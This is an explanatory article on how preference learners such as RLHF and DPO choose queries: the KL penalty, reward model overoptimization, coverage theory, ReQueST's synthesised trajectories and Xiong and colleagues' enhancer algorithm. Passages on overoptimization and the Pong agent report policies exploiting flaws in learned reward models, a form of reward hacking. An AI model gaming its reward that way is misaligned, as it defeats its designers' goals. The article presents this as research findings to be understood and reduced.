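# How preference learners choose queries outside their training data

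## Why a preference learner needs answers about unfamiliar behaviour

Preference learning methods train an AI system from people's choices between examples of its behaviour. They suit tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a rule to score it. For example, almost anyone can watch two backflips and pick the better one, though few people could specify the joint movements of a good backflip. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 2 all included a stage of this kind in training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A training run generates far more behaviour than people can judge, so the designer has to choose which small fraction to show them.

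### The loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described the loop that most later work follows. A policy, the neural network that picks the system's actions, acts for a while in its environment. An algorithm cuts two short segments from the recordings and asks a person which is better. This request is called a preference query. A second network, the reward model, learns to assign each segment a predicted reward that agrees with the answers so far. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to collect more predicted reward, and the loop repeats with new recordings. With 900 queries and less than an hour of human time, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do one backflip after another. For a language model, a prompt takes the place of the environment, and the person compares two responses to it.

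Getting from answers to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of responses a and b, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose a has reward 2 and b has reward 1. The gap is 1, so the judge picks a with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 3 raises this to 95%, and a gap of zero lowers it to 50%. Fitting the reward model means finding the reward function under which the recorded answers are most probable. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better option is obvious.

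All of this fits the reward model to pairs that someone has judged. Its score for a response unlike any in those pairs is an extrapolation, which the fitting procedure does not check.

### Keeping the policy near its starting point

The usual defence is to penalise the policy for departing from the model it started as, the reference policy. Training then maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − η · KL(π ‖ π₀)

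where x is a prompt, a is a response drawn from the policy π, π₀ is the reference policy and η sets the price of departure. The KL divergence measures that departure in nats. To compute it, draw responses from π, take the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under π than under π₀, and average. A policy that always gave one particular answer, to which the reference policy assigns a probability of one in eight, would sit log 8 or about 2.1 nats away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it holds the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the responses from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

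The objective has an exact solution:

π*(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) · exp(r(x, a) / η)

The new policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 999 times in 1,000 and an odd one once, and the reward model scores the odd one higher by 1. With η = 1, the odd answer stays rare, at about 0.3%. With η = 0.1, its factor is e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000, times the ordinary answer's, and it takes 96% of the probability, at a KL divergence of 6.4 nats. If the designers collected 300 pairs of responses to this prompt from the reference policy, there is a 55% chance that the odd answer appears in none of them. In that case, the new policy would almost always give an answer that no human had judged directly.

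Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that the reward equals η · log(π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels and the loss can be applied directly to the policy. Minimising this loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Standard DPO uses a dataset that is complete before training begins.

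### When the answers stop coming

Christiano and colleagues tried training the reward model only on queries from the start of training. In the Atari game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never scored any, so volleys went on indefinitely. A program with access to the true game score provided the labels, so human error cannot explain the result. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and the policy then reached situations where the missing part mattered.

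Five years later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a simulated judge and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. As they optimised against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the judge's score rose, peaked and fell. Where d is the square root of the KL divergence, the judge's score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction at n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats.

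Their explanation is that the policy's responses drift away from those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy keeps scoring longer answers higher, however long they get. Gao and colleagues expected this drift to be the main cause of the decline, though they did not isolate it. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early, because the judge's score at any given distance from the starting policy was no higher with the penalty than without it. They cautioned that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds, the penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model but does not improve the reward model itself.

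Dropping the separate reward model does not help much with overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. With GPT-4 as the simulated judge, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

The most recent confirmation is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which proves that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly like √min(log M, K). The log M term comes from the paper's model, in which the quality of each response is drawn independently from a normal distribution. A response that no comparison includes is therefore average as far as the learner can tell, so any gain has to come from the judged responses. There are at most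 2M of them, and the best of 2M normal draws grows only like √(2 log 2M).

Their experiments used a judge of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M accounted for 99% of the variation in peak reward, against 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M fit equally well there, so the exact shape is less certain than the flattening. As the number of comparisons grows 500-fold across the experiments, √log M grows by 40%. The independence assumption is severe because it rules out applying an answer about one response to similar ones, which is what a well-chosen query exploits. The theorem also covers only pairs fixed without knowledge of the rewards, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

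### Coverage, and what fresh answers buy

Theorists use "coverage" to mean how well a dataset represents the behaviour of the policy one wants to evaluate or learn. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) measure it by the largest ratio of a response's probability under that policy to its probability under the policy that supplied the data. A large ratio means poor coverage. In the arithmetic above, the odd answer's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.96, a ratio of about 960.

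Global coverage requires a bound on this ratio for every possible policy, while local coverage requires one only for policies within a set KL divergence of the reference policy. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy, but that local coverage is enough for methods that sample from the current policy during training and measure the KL divergence on those samples. DPO needs the stronger condition because its loss involves only the responses in the dataset, so the probability of a response outside the dataset can grow without affecting the loss. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) points out that global coverage is unattainable in practice because the number of possible responses is exponentially large.

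Sampling from the current policy is one remedy, and getting new labels for those samples is a stronger one. Gao and colleagues calculated that training a fresh reward model k times along the way would add β · d · log k to the final score, assuming α and β stay the same from round to round, but they did not run the experiment. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) later proved a theorem about DPO in rounds in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Each batch of queries is on-policy, meaning that the current policy generates it. A large enough batch moves the policy closer to the target, which gives the next batch better coverage. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε then grows like log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² in the worst case for a learner limited to samples from the starting policy. At ε = 0.01, these are about 5 and 10,000, ignoring constant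 factors.

The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry judges and rewards that are linear in known features, but it involves no deliberate exploration. All the variety comes from the policy's own randomness, which is called passive exploration. A method for choosing queries therefore has to outperform passive exploration, since outperforming a frozen dataset is only weak evidence that choosing queries helps.

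### Out of which distribution?

Researchers use "out of distribution" in at least three senses, which are easy to confuse in arguments about query choice. A query may show behaviour unlike any in the labelled data. It may contain responses that the current policy would almost never produce. Or its prompt may be unlike any of the training prompts, even if the responses are ordinary.

A chat model whose labelled comparisons all involve one-paragraph answers may start, after some rounds of training, to write two-page answers with headings. A query comparing two of these longer answers lies outside the labelled data but is typical of the current policy's behaviour. The learner badly needs the label, because the policy is acting on scores that the reward model has extrapolated. The reverse case is also common. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in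 Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that developers often train small models on UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses come from a pool of other models, including GPT-4. A labelled response in that dataset can therefore be one that the small model would seldom write.

Aouad and colleagues tested on 128 prompts that were absent from training but not unusual, since the training and test prompts came from the same public collection and about a third of each set concerned coding.

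### How strange should a query be?

A query close to what people have already judged is easy to answer and teaches little. If a reward model correctly gives one response a 95% chance of winning, the answer provides a little over a quarter of a bit of information on average, compared with one bit when the chances are even. But a prediction of 50% can mean either that the model lacks the data to predict the answer or that the two responses are equally good. Only the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, shrinks with more data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) warns that ranking queries by how random the answer looks tends to select near-ties, which are also the hardest pairs for a person to judge.

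Very strange queries can also waste effort. Answers about situations the policy will never reach improve the reward model where it won't be used. The judge may also be unable to give a useful answer. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two segments as incomparable and then left the pair out of the data, so the model learned nothing from the time people spent on it. With human feedback, their system never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert, and they suspected that short clips of the game confused the judges.

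An acquisition function scores and ranks candidate queries before any goes to the judge. It has to balance several considerations, which Kaufmann and colleagues list as uncertainty, closeness to the current policy, ease of answering, quality of the behaviour shown, variety and cost. They consider it an open question which function suits which task.

An acquisition function, which ranks candidate queries, can also only choose from the candidates it is given. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they would show, all from recordings of the policy's own behaviour, and kept those on which three reward models disagreed most. In some tasks, this rule did worse than picking pairs at random. If the current policy produces some behaviour once in a million attempts, a pool of 1,000 attempts has a 99.9% chance of not including it, in which case no acquisition function can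 choose it.

Generation changes the pool of possible queries by changing the behaviour policy, which produces the behaviour the judge sees. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that most systems reuse whatever behaviour training has produced. A system that produces behaviour specifically for queries will sometimes visit situations that look bad, because a judgement there would improve the reward model. Xiong and colleagues use two policies. The main agent gives the best current answer, and the enhancer supplies a second response that makes the comparison informative.

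## Synthesising hypothetical behaviour for people to judge

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) generated the behaviour for their queries in a learned simulator instead of taking it from the current policy. With their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), a person can judge a clip of a car leaving the road before any car has done so. The method is meant for tasks where some mistakes are too serious to make even once and nobody has specified them to the agent.

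### From random recordings to a trained agent

ReQueST starts from recordings of an agent taking random actions, with no person involved. These train a generative model, which assigns a probability to any trajectory τ, a sequence of states s and actions a:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · ∏ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The first factor describes where episodes start. The others form the dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. When the states are images, an encoder compresses each one into a short list of numbers, and ReQueST searches over those numbers instead of pixels.

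The ideal query would be the one whose answer most improves the final agent, but computing that improvement is infeasible. ReQueST uses four cheaper acquisition functions and synthesises one trajectory for each in every round. In a car-racing game, they produced recognisably different clips:

| What the trajectory maximises | Purpose | Clip in the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among an ensemble of reward models | Get labels likely to change the predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
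| Predicted reward | Catch bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Negative predicted reward | Add examples of unsafe states | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Distance from trajectories already labelled | Vary the data | The car stays still |

In the original method, the user labels every transition in the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral instead of making comparisons. Each label has a fixed reward, for example 1, −10 and 0 respectively in a navigation task. ReQueST then refits an ensemble of four classifiers to all the labels so far. The rounds continue until the user is satisfied with the reward model. An agent acts only after that, planning by simulating action sequences in the dynamics model and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward.

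### The price of an unlikely trajectory

Each synthetic trajectory solves

τ_query = argmax over τ of [ J(τ) + λ · log p(τ) ]

where J is the acquisition function and λ sets the price of being unlikely. The second term resembles the KL penalty, but it restrains the queries and not the trained policy. "Unlikely" here is relative to the recordings that trained the generative model, not to the labelled data.

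With λ = 0, the search can choose every state freely, so a trajectory can jump between states that no action connects. The encoder still limits the search to images that the compressed numbers can represent.

A moderate λ allows an unlikely query to be chosen if it is informative enough. In a digit-recognition test, Reddy and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for the uncertainty queries. Disagreement among four models cannot exceed log 4, or about 1.4 nats, so the chosen image can be at most 14 nats (a factor of about a million) less likely than the generative model's most typical image. Halving λ would square that factor.

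At the other extreme, λ = ∞ in Reddy and colleagues' notation, the search chooses only the actions, and the dynamics model determines the states. The generative model does not penalise the actions themselves, so the search can still steer a car off the road, but it cannot place the car there directly.

### What the 2019 experiments tested

Reddy and colleagues simulated users who labelled according to the true reward. The main baselines drew their queries from real behaviour in the training environment, produced either by an agent maximising the current reward model, as in Christiano and colleagues' loop, or by random actions.

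In the navigation task, an agent moves around a square containing a goal and a trap. It starts in the corner near the goal in training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, in testing. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models missed every unsafe state, and their agents failed 75% of the time. A chart in Leike and Reddy (2019), *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, shows ReQueST's agent reaching the goal in roughly 60–80% of test episodes and the baselines' agents in none.

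The baselines rarely visited the trap in training either, so they did not learn about it. The result therefore shows that ReQueST can teach an agent about a danger it has never encountered, not that it prevented accidents during training. The synthetic queries also exposed a second error in the reward model, which early on extrapolated that moving up and to the right beyond the goal was good. The reward-maximising queries therefore landed in the far corner, where the simulated user labelled them neutral.

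The best λ differed between tasks. In the navigation task, each query was a single step from the starting corner, and the agent could move at most 0.01 of the square's width per step. No query could therefore show the trap with λ = ∞, and only λ = 0 worked. Reddy and colleagues designed the task that way as a sanity check. For digits, where training used 5 to 9 and testing used 0 to 4, an intermediate value did best. In the racing game, where training and test episodes started the same way, λ = ∞ did best. ReQueST's reward in that game peaked near 1,700, while the baselines stayed under 1,000.

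Sampling at random from the generative model took more queries in all three domains, so the acquisition functions helped beyond what the model alone provided. When the starting conditions stayed the same, however, ReQueST did no better than the baselines on digits and navigation, and sometimes did worse.

Reddy and colleagues did not test a learned simulator far from its data in any of the three domains. They wrote the navigation dynamics by hand, trained the digit generator on all ten digits, and used racing queries that followed the dynamics model's predictions.

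### Using comparisons instead of labels

Reddy and colleagues mention pairwise comparisons only as an option. Using them would require summing the reward model's predictions over each clip, because the Bradley–Terry model would compare the two totals. The acquisition function would have to score pairs of clips, since a clip that is informative on its own may be useless next to a similar one. Each answer would also provide less information, because a pair of 50-step clips would yield one comparison instead of 100 labels.

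In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) reused their planner's simulated trajectories as candidate queries. The planner refines action sequences over several iterations in a learned dynamics model, and they kept the trajectories from every iteration because the final ones look too alike to compare. From this pool, they chose the pairs whose answers should reveal most about the reward.

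In a simple maze, Liu and colleagues' agent reached the goal every time after 60 error-free synthetic comparisons and 30 training runs. PEBBLE, a method with no dynamics model, needed 200 runs. But Liu and colleagues had already used 1,000 runs to train the dynamics model, against 150 for PEBBLE's warm-up, so their total was higher. Their method saves runs only when several users share one dynamics model. Their agent also acts in the real environment between queries, so it loses ReQueST's main safety advantage.

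Comparisons also don't record how good or bad each clip is on its own. If both clips show a car on the grass, the person can say which is better but not that both are unacceptable. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) studied this with real users in the racing game in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. Beyond about 20 minutes of labelling, comparisons produced better driving than transition labels collected in the same time, but no clear reduction in time on the grass. Time on the grass clearly fell only when the researchers first asked whether each clip was safe and gave a preference for a safe clip over an unsafe one more weight than an ordinary preference.

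They also replaced the trajectory search with a person driving inside the simulator. ReQueST took 3 minutes 14 seconds to synthesise each 50-step clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips used to train its best model. The user, who made some mistakes on purpose, produced enough clips in five minutes. With the same kind of labels, the agent trained on the user's clips also scored higher, though the evidence for a difference was weak (p = 0.06 over ten test episodes).

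### How far to trust the simulator

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST on a harder task. The agent sees a three-dimensional arena in first person and has to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena carefully, and these recordings replaced the random ones. Contractors then spent another 10 hours drawing reward curves under synthetic clips to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips used random actions, and the next 200 maximised or minimised the predicted reward.

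The resulting agent ate two apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three but fell more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the rest were all mistakes contractors made while recording.

Rahtz and colleagues then deleted every recording that contained a fall, retrained the simulator and collected new reward curves. The agent's safety did not change significantly. This is the best evidence that the simulator's training data need not include disasters, but the contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent came close to the edge, so the simulator never had to depict a fall correctly. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks have no such near-misses. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly.

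The simulator had visible faults too. In a version of the task with dangerous blocks, blocks missing from the first frame could appear in arbitrary places. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours.

Kazantzidis and colleagues measured how gradually such a system degrades as its simulator gets less training data. With 25 recorded episodes instead of 600, the simulator could barely draw turns, but the car still drove fairly well. With 10, planning broke down.

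Searching for extreme trajectories can make a faulty simulator more harmful, because a high predicted reward may come from an error in the reward model or the simulated dynamics. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a simulated maze runner that reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. A judge asked which run is better may choose the impossible one, and that choice would reinforce the error.

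Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose correcting the dynamics model by asking people which of two clips is more physically realistic. The answers train the model through the Bradley–Terry formula, with each trajectory's log-likelihood, log p(τ), in place of its reward. People would thus correct the log-likelihood, which ReQueST takes as given. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the model's accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2% when the queries targeted uncertain transitions, and to 93.2% when they did not. However, a program with access to the true dynamics gave the answers, so the experiment did not test whether people spot impossible physics as easily as the researchers expect.

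### Can people judge what they are shown?

Reddy and colleagues used simulated users, so they could not measure human error, but they did have trouble making clips legible. In the racing game, even a high finite λ produced incomprehensible clips, so they had to start each clip from a real frame and restrict the search further.

Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to draw a reward of zero when a clip was too blurry to follow, and to treat a half-visible apple as absent. The data therefore recorded these cases as neutral behaviour, whereas Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that people could not compare. A distorted clip of a hazard could thus teach the reward model that the hazard is harmless. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that poor simulated video caused most of their reward model's mistakes, though they could not rule out that contractors drew rewards inconsistently.

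Kazantzidis and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of how consistently people judge simulated behaviour. Two people went through the same 600 pairs of simulated driving clips. Both skipped 172 pairs and only one skipped another 38, often because the simulator had distorted the scene or the case was ambiguous. When both answered, they disagreed on 6 of the 293 pairs that included unsafe driving (2%) and 22 of the 97 that did not (23%).

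People agreed well on safety only after setting aside about a third of the queries, which probably included many of the strangest. Two people can also agree and both be wrong. When Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately corrupted answers on the unsafe pairs, the safety benefit broke down once more than 15% of those answers were wrong.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) avoids distorted video by showing people numbers instead. A language model proposes a few measurable features, such as the share of people critically ill and the strictness of a lockdown. In each query, people compare two invented sets of feature totals that differ in at most two features. Many of the combinations may be physically impossible.

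In a simulated insulin-dosing task, a language model answered the queries using a written statement of the goals. The learned reward's ranking of trajectories had a correlation of 0.85 with the true reward's ranking, compared with 0.27 for a reward function that a language model wrote directly from the same statement. The method did worse than a directly written reward function on one traffic-control objective. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have not yet tested the method with human judges, and they leave open whether people can reason meaningfully about outcomes that could never happen.

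## Choosing a second policy to make comparisons informative

A language model does not need a learned simulator to show people unfamiliar behaviour, because any text it writes is a real response. Designers can therefore search over the policies that write the responses, whereas ReQueST searched over single trajectories. Xiong and colleagues developed this approach in an algorithm, first posted in 2023, that chooses a main agent and an enhancer for each round of queries. It chooses the enhancer by solving a constrained optimisation problem. The constraint limits how strange a query can be by limiting how much a policy may differ from the current one, and the limit is looser for policies whose reward is more uncertain.

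### Two policies with different jobs

In each round, the algorithm draws a batch of m prompts from a fixed distribution, so it controls the responses but not the prompts. The main agent writes one response to each prompt and the enhancer writes the other. A judge picks the better response in every pair. The algorithm then refits the reward model to all the judge's choices so far and chooses two new policies.

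The main agent maximises the KL-penalised objective under the current reward estimate r̂, without deliberately exploring, so its policy π₁ is the reference policy π₀ reweighted by exp(r̂/η). If r̂ underrates some kind of response, the main agent on its own would rarely write one, so judges would rarely see one and the estimate could stay wrong. The enhancer is meant to help correct such errors. Its responses can be worse than the main agent's, as long as comparing the two improves the reward model, because only the main agent has to end up good.

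### Measuring what the answers have not tested

The theory assumes a linear reward r(x, a) = θ · φ(x, a), where θ is a vector of unknown weights and φ is a known function that turns prompt x and response a into d numbers, called features. The Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences, so comparing responses a and b gives information about θ only along the feature difference z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b).

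The algorithm keeps a record of the differences it has asked about in a d-by-d covariance matrix:

V = κI + z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and κ is a positive constant that keeps V invertible. A large diagonal entry in V means that judges have often compared responses that differ in the corresponding feature.

To find the uncertainty of a new comparison z, take any two candidate weight vectors and let u be the difference between them. On the new pair, their predicted reward gaps differ by |u · z|, which is the out-of-sample error. On the pairs already judged, they differ by a total of √(uᵀVu), apart from the small contribution of κ. This is the in-sample error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the ratio of the two:

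|u · z| / √(uᵀVu) ≤ √(zᵀV⁻¹z)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty norm of z. The bound is tight because u = V⁻¹z reaches it. Two reward functions can therefore disagree on a new comparison by at most the uncertainty norm times their disagreement on the old ones.

The fitted weights also come close to the true ones on the old comparisons. With high probability, their in-sample error is at most some number β, which grows with the number of features and shrinks as the batches get larger. Multiplying β by the norm then gives the largest plausible error in a predicted reward gap. For a whole policy π, Xiong and colleagues use the average features of its responses, φ(x, π), and measure them against the main agent's:

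U(π) = β · (uncertainty norm of φ(x, π) − φ(x, π₁))

U measures only epistemic uncertainty, so it is small for two kinds of response that judges have compared hundreds of times, even if the judges are still evenly split.

### How far the enhancer may go

The enhancer is the policy that solves

maximise U(π) subject to η · KL(π ‖ π₁) ≤ U(π)

Xiong and colleagues describe the left side of the constraint as how far the enhancer goes and the right side as how much information it can get. There is also a more exact reading. Rearranging the formula for the main agent, as Rafailov and colleagues did for DPO, gives r̂ = η · log(π₁/π₀) plus a constant C for each prompt. Substituting this into the KL-penalised objective shows how the current reward model values any other policy:

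Ĵ(π) = C − η · KL(π ‖ π₁)

η times the KL divergence equals the loss that the reward model predicts from using π instead of the main agent. U(π) is the largest plausible error in that prediction. A policy meets the constraint when its predicted loss is no greater than U(π), which means the answers so far do not rule out that the policy is at least as good as the main agent.

At least one policy, the main agent, always qualifies. Its KL divergence from itself and its uncertainty relative to itself are both zero, so the two sides of the condition are equal.

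The optimal policy π* almost always qualifies too. Its true value is at least as high as the main agent's. Writing θ* for the true weights and θ̂ for the fitted ones,

0 ≤ J(π*) − J(π₁) = (θ* − θ̂) · (φ(x, π*) − φ(x, π₁)) − η · KL(π* ‖ π₁)

The first term on the right is the error in the estimated reward gap, which is at most U(π*) with high probability. The KL cost therefore cannot exceed U(π*), or the whole expression would be negative. This is why Xiong and colleagues call the permitted policies a confidence set. (The algorithm as printed averages the KL divergence over prompts but sums the uncertainty over the batch. The proof sums both, which agrees with the form above.)

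### A worked example

Suppose there are two features, with the parameters set to κ = 1, β = 1 and η = 0.1. Judges have compared 99 pairs that differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second, so V has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

If a policy's average features differ from the main agent's by 0.5 along the first feature, the uncertainty of that difference is 0.5/√100 = 0.05. The uncertainty is 0.5/√1 = 0.5 if the difference lies along the second feature instead. Dividing by η gives the permitted KL divergence, which is 0.5 nats along the well-tested first feature and 5 nats along the untested second one.

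Suppose each feature is 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it does not. The first trait is a bulleted list and the second is a joke, and the main agent includes each in 1% of its answers. A policy that joked in every answer would be log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the main agent. Its average for the untested joke feature would differ from the main agent's by 0.99, so its limit would be 9.9 nats and it would easily qualify. A policy that used a bulleted list in every answer would be just as far away, but its limit would be 0.99 nats, so it would not qualify. If bulleted lists were the only change, a policy could use them in no more than about 5% of its answers.

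The constraint also permits behaviour that passive exploration would miss. If the main agent joked once in a million answers, a policy that joked in nearly 6% of its answers would still qualify.

The higher limit is temporary. After 99 more comparisons that differ by one unit in the second feature, that feature's diagonal entry also reaches 100, and the limit for a difference of 0.5 falls from 5 nats to 0.5 nats.

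V measures how far a query is from the labelled data, and the KL divergence measures how far it is from the main agent's behaviour. ReQueST penalised unlikely trajectories at a fixed rate, regardless of how informative they were. In this method, how far a query may depart from the main agent's behaviour depends on what the judges have already compared.

### Why the main agent improves

The equation for the optimal policy also implies that the main agent's shortfall, J(π*) − J(π₁), is at most U(π*). The enhancer has the highest uncertainty in a set that contains π*, so the shortfall is also at most the enhancer's uncertainty. Comparing the main agent with the enhancer adds their feature differences to V, which reduces the enhancer's uncertainty.

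Xiong and colleagues cite a lemma that limits how many comparisons in a sequence can have an uncertainty norm above any given threshold. With two features, κ = 1 and feature differences of length at most 1, no more than 45 comparisons can have a norm above 0.5. With 100 features instead, the limit is about 2,300.

This argument does not use the KL constraint. An enhancer chosen from all policies would have at least as much uncertainty as π* and would serve the main agent equally well. The constraint protects the quality of the enhancer's own responses. The reward model predicts that the enhancer π₂ is worse than the main agent by at most U(π₂), and the error in that prediction is also at most U(π₂). The enhancer's true value is therefore no more than 2U(π₂) below the main agent's.

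The enhancer may give poor responses only where the judge's answers are correspondingly informative, and it too approaches the optimal policy as the uncertainty shrinks. Xiong and colleagues proved that when the algorithm asks one query per round, the combined regret of both policies (their total shortfall from the best policy) over T rounds grows only like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. That would matter to a company that collects comparisons from its own users, because they have to read both responses. The constraint should also exclude most gibberish, even though no judge has compared it with anything, because a chat model is extremely unlikely to write it.

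### How many comparisons the guarantee needs

The theorem states that the main agent comes within ε of the optimal policy after a number of comparisons of order

d² / (γ²ε²)

ignoring logarithms. The algorithm collects them over roughly d log d rounds, with d/(γ²ε²) comparisons in each. The constant γ equals 1/(2 + eᴮ + e⁻ᴮ), where B is the largest allowed length of θ. It is small when rewards can differ widely, because a judge who nearly always picks the same response reveals little about the size of the gap. This hides an exponential cost in B, which *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) sets out to remove.

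With 10 features, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 36 rounds of about 26,000 comparisons, or 930,000 in total, ignoring constant factors. Halving ε quadruples the total. The theorem guarantees a good main agent in at least one round, but not necessarily the last, so the algorithm ends by using a validation set to choose among the main agents from all rounds.

The bound depends on the number of features that determine the reward, but not on the number of possible responses or the size of the language model. It also has no coverage term. Unlike DPO on a fixed dataset, this algorithm can start with no data and collect what it needs.

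The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The judges must follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward must be exactly linear in features known beforehand, and the designer must be able to solve both optimisation problems exactly. The theorem gives an upper bound for one algorithm, so it does not prove that passive exploration would need more comparisons. Kim and colleagues' bound for passive on-policy sampling grows only like log(1/ε).

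### When old data can replace exploration

Xiong and colleagues also describe a hybrid option, which skips the search and takes the second response from a fixed reference policy, usually the model that training started from. It requires an existing dataset that distinguishes the optimal policy from the reference policy, meaning that the uncertainty norm of the difference between their average features is small. This requirement is much weaker than global coverage because it concerns only one direction in feature space.

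If there are about as many old comparisons as new ones, the total needed is of order (d² + dC²)/(γ²ε²), where C is larger when the old data test that direction less. Equal numbers are realistic, since Llama 2's developers started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected 1.4 million more.

New comparisons help even when the old data are good. As the main agent approaches the optimal policy, comparing it with the reference policy tests approximately the direction that matters. But if the old data lack some valuable kind of response, neither policy may ever produce it, because the reference policy doesn't change and the main agent follows the reward model. Designers also can't check beforehand whether the old data are good enough, because that depends on the optimal policy they are looking for.

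Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, doubt that a fixed dataset provides good coverage for language models. They considered training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model on responses from the 7-billion-parameter version, and measured an average KL divergence of 456 nats between the two. This is strong evidence against coverage in the sense of probability ratios, but weaker evidence against coverage in the linear theory, where an answer about one response also gives information about others with similar features.

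### What the 3B experiments tested

Xiong and colleagues used the hybrid option in their main experiments. They trained Open-LLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter model, on prompts from Anthropic's public dataset of conversations with a helpful assistant. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, served as the simulated judge. They call its score the gold reward and measure it relative to the starting model.

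Offline DPO trained on 77,000 comparisons collected in advance. The hybrid run used the same number, but only 25,000 came from the offline data. It trained on those first, then obtained labels for the other 52,000 over two more rounds, pairing responses from the newly trained model with responses from the starting model.

The other two baselines were RSO (rejection sampling optimisation) and multi-step RSO. RSO fits a reward model to the offline labels, uses it to select and label new responses, and then trains on those responses with DPO. Multi-step RSO, which Xiong and colleagues introduced, does this in three stages so that the policy moves a shorter distance each time.

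| Method | New answers from the judge during training | Gold reward, familiar prompts | Gold reward, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | None | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| RSO | None | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | None | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Hybrid option | 52,000 | 2.67 | 2.46 |

The familiar prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, and the unfamiliar ones came from UltraFeedback. The hybrid option did best on both. On 100 familiar prompts, GPT-4 preferred the hybrid's response to offline DPO's 42 times, preferred DPO's 13 times and called the other 45 ties. For unfamiliar prompts, the published GPT-4 summary score is 59%, but the published counts of wins, losses and ties work out to 52%.

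None of these runs tests the constrained search, because the second policy was always the starting model. They also don't show whether pairing two different policies helps, because no run drew both responses from the current model. The value of fresh labels is uncertain too, because multi-step RSO achieved about 85% of the hybrid option's gain over offline DPO without any new labels from the judge. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from longer responses. The hybrid model's average response grew by 63% over the three rounds and ended 9% longer than offline DPO's.

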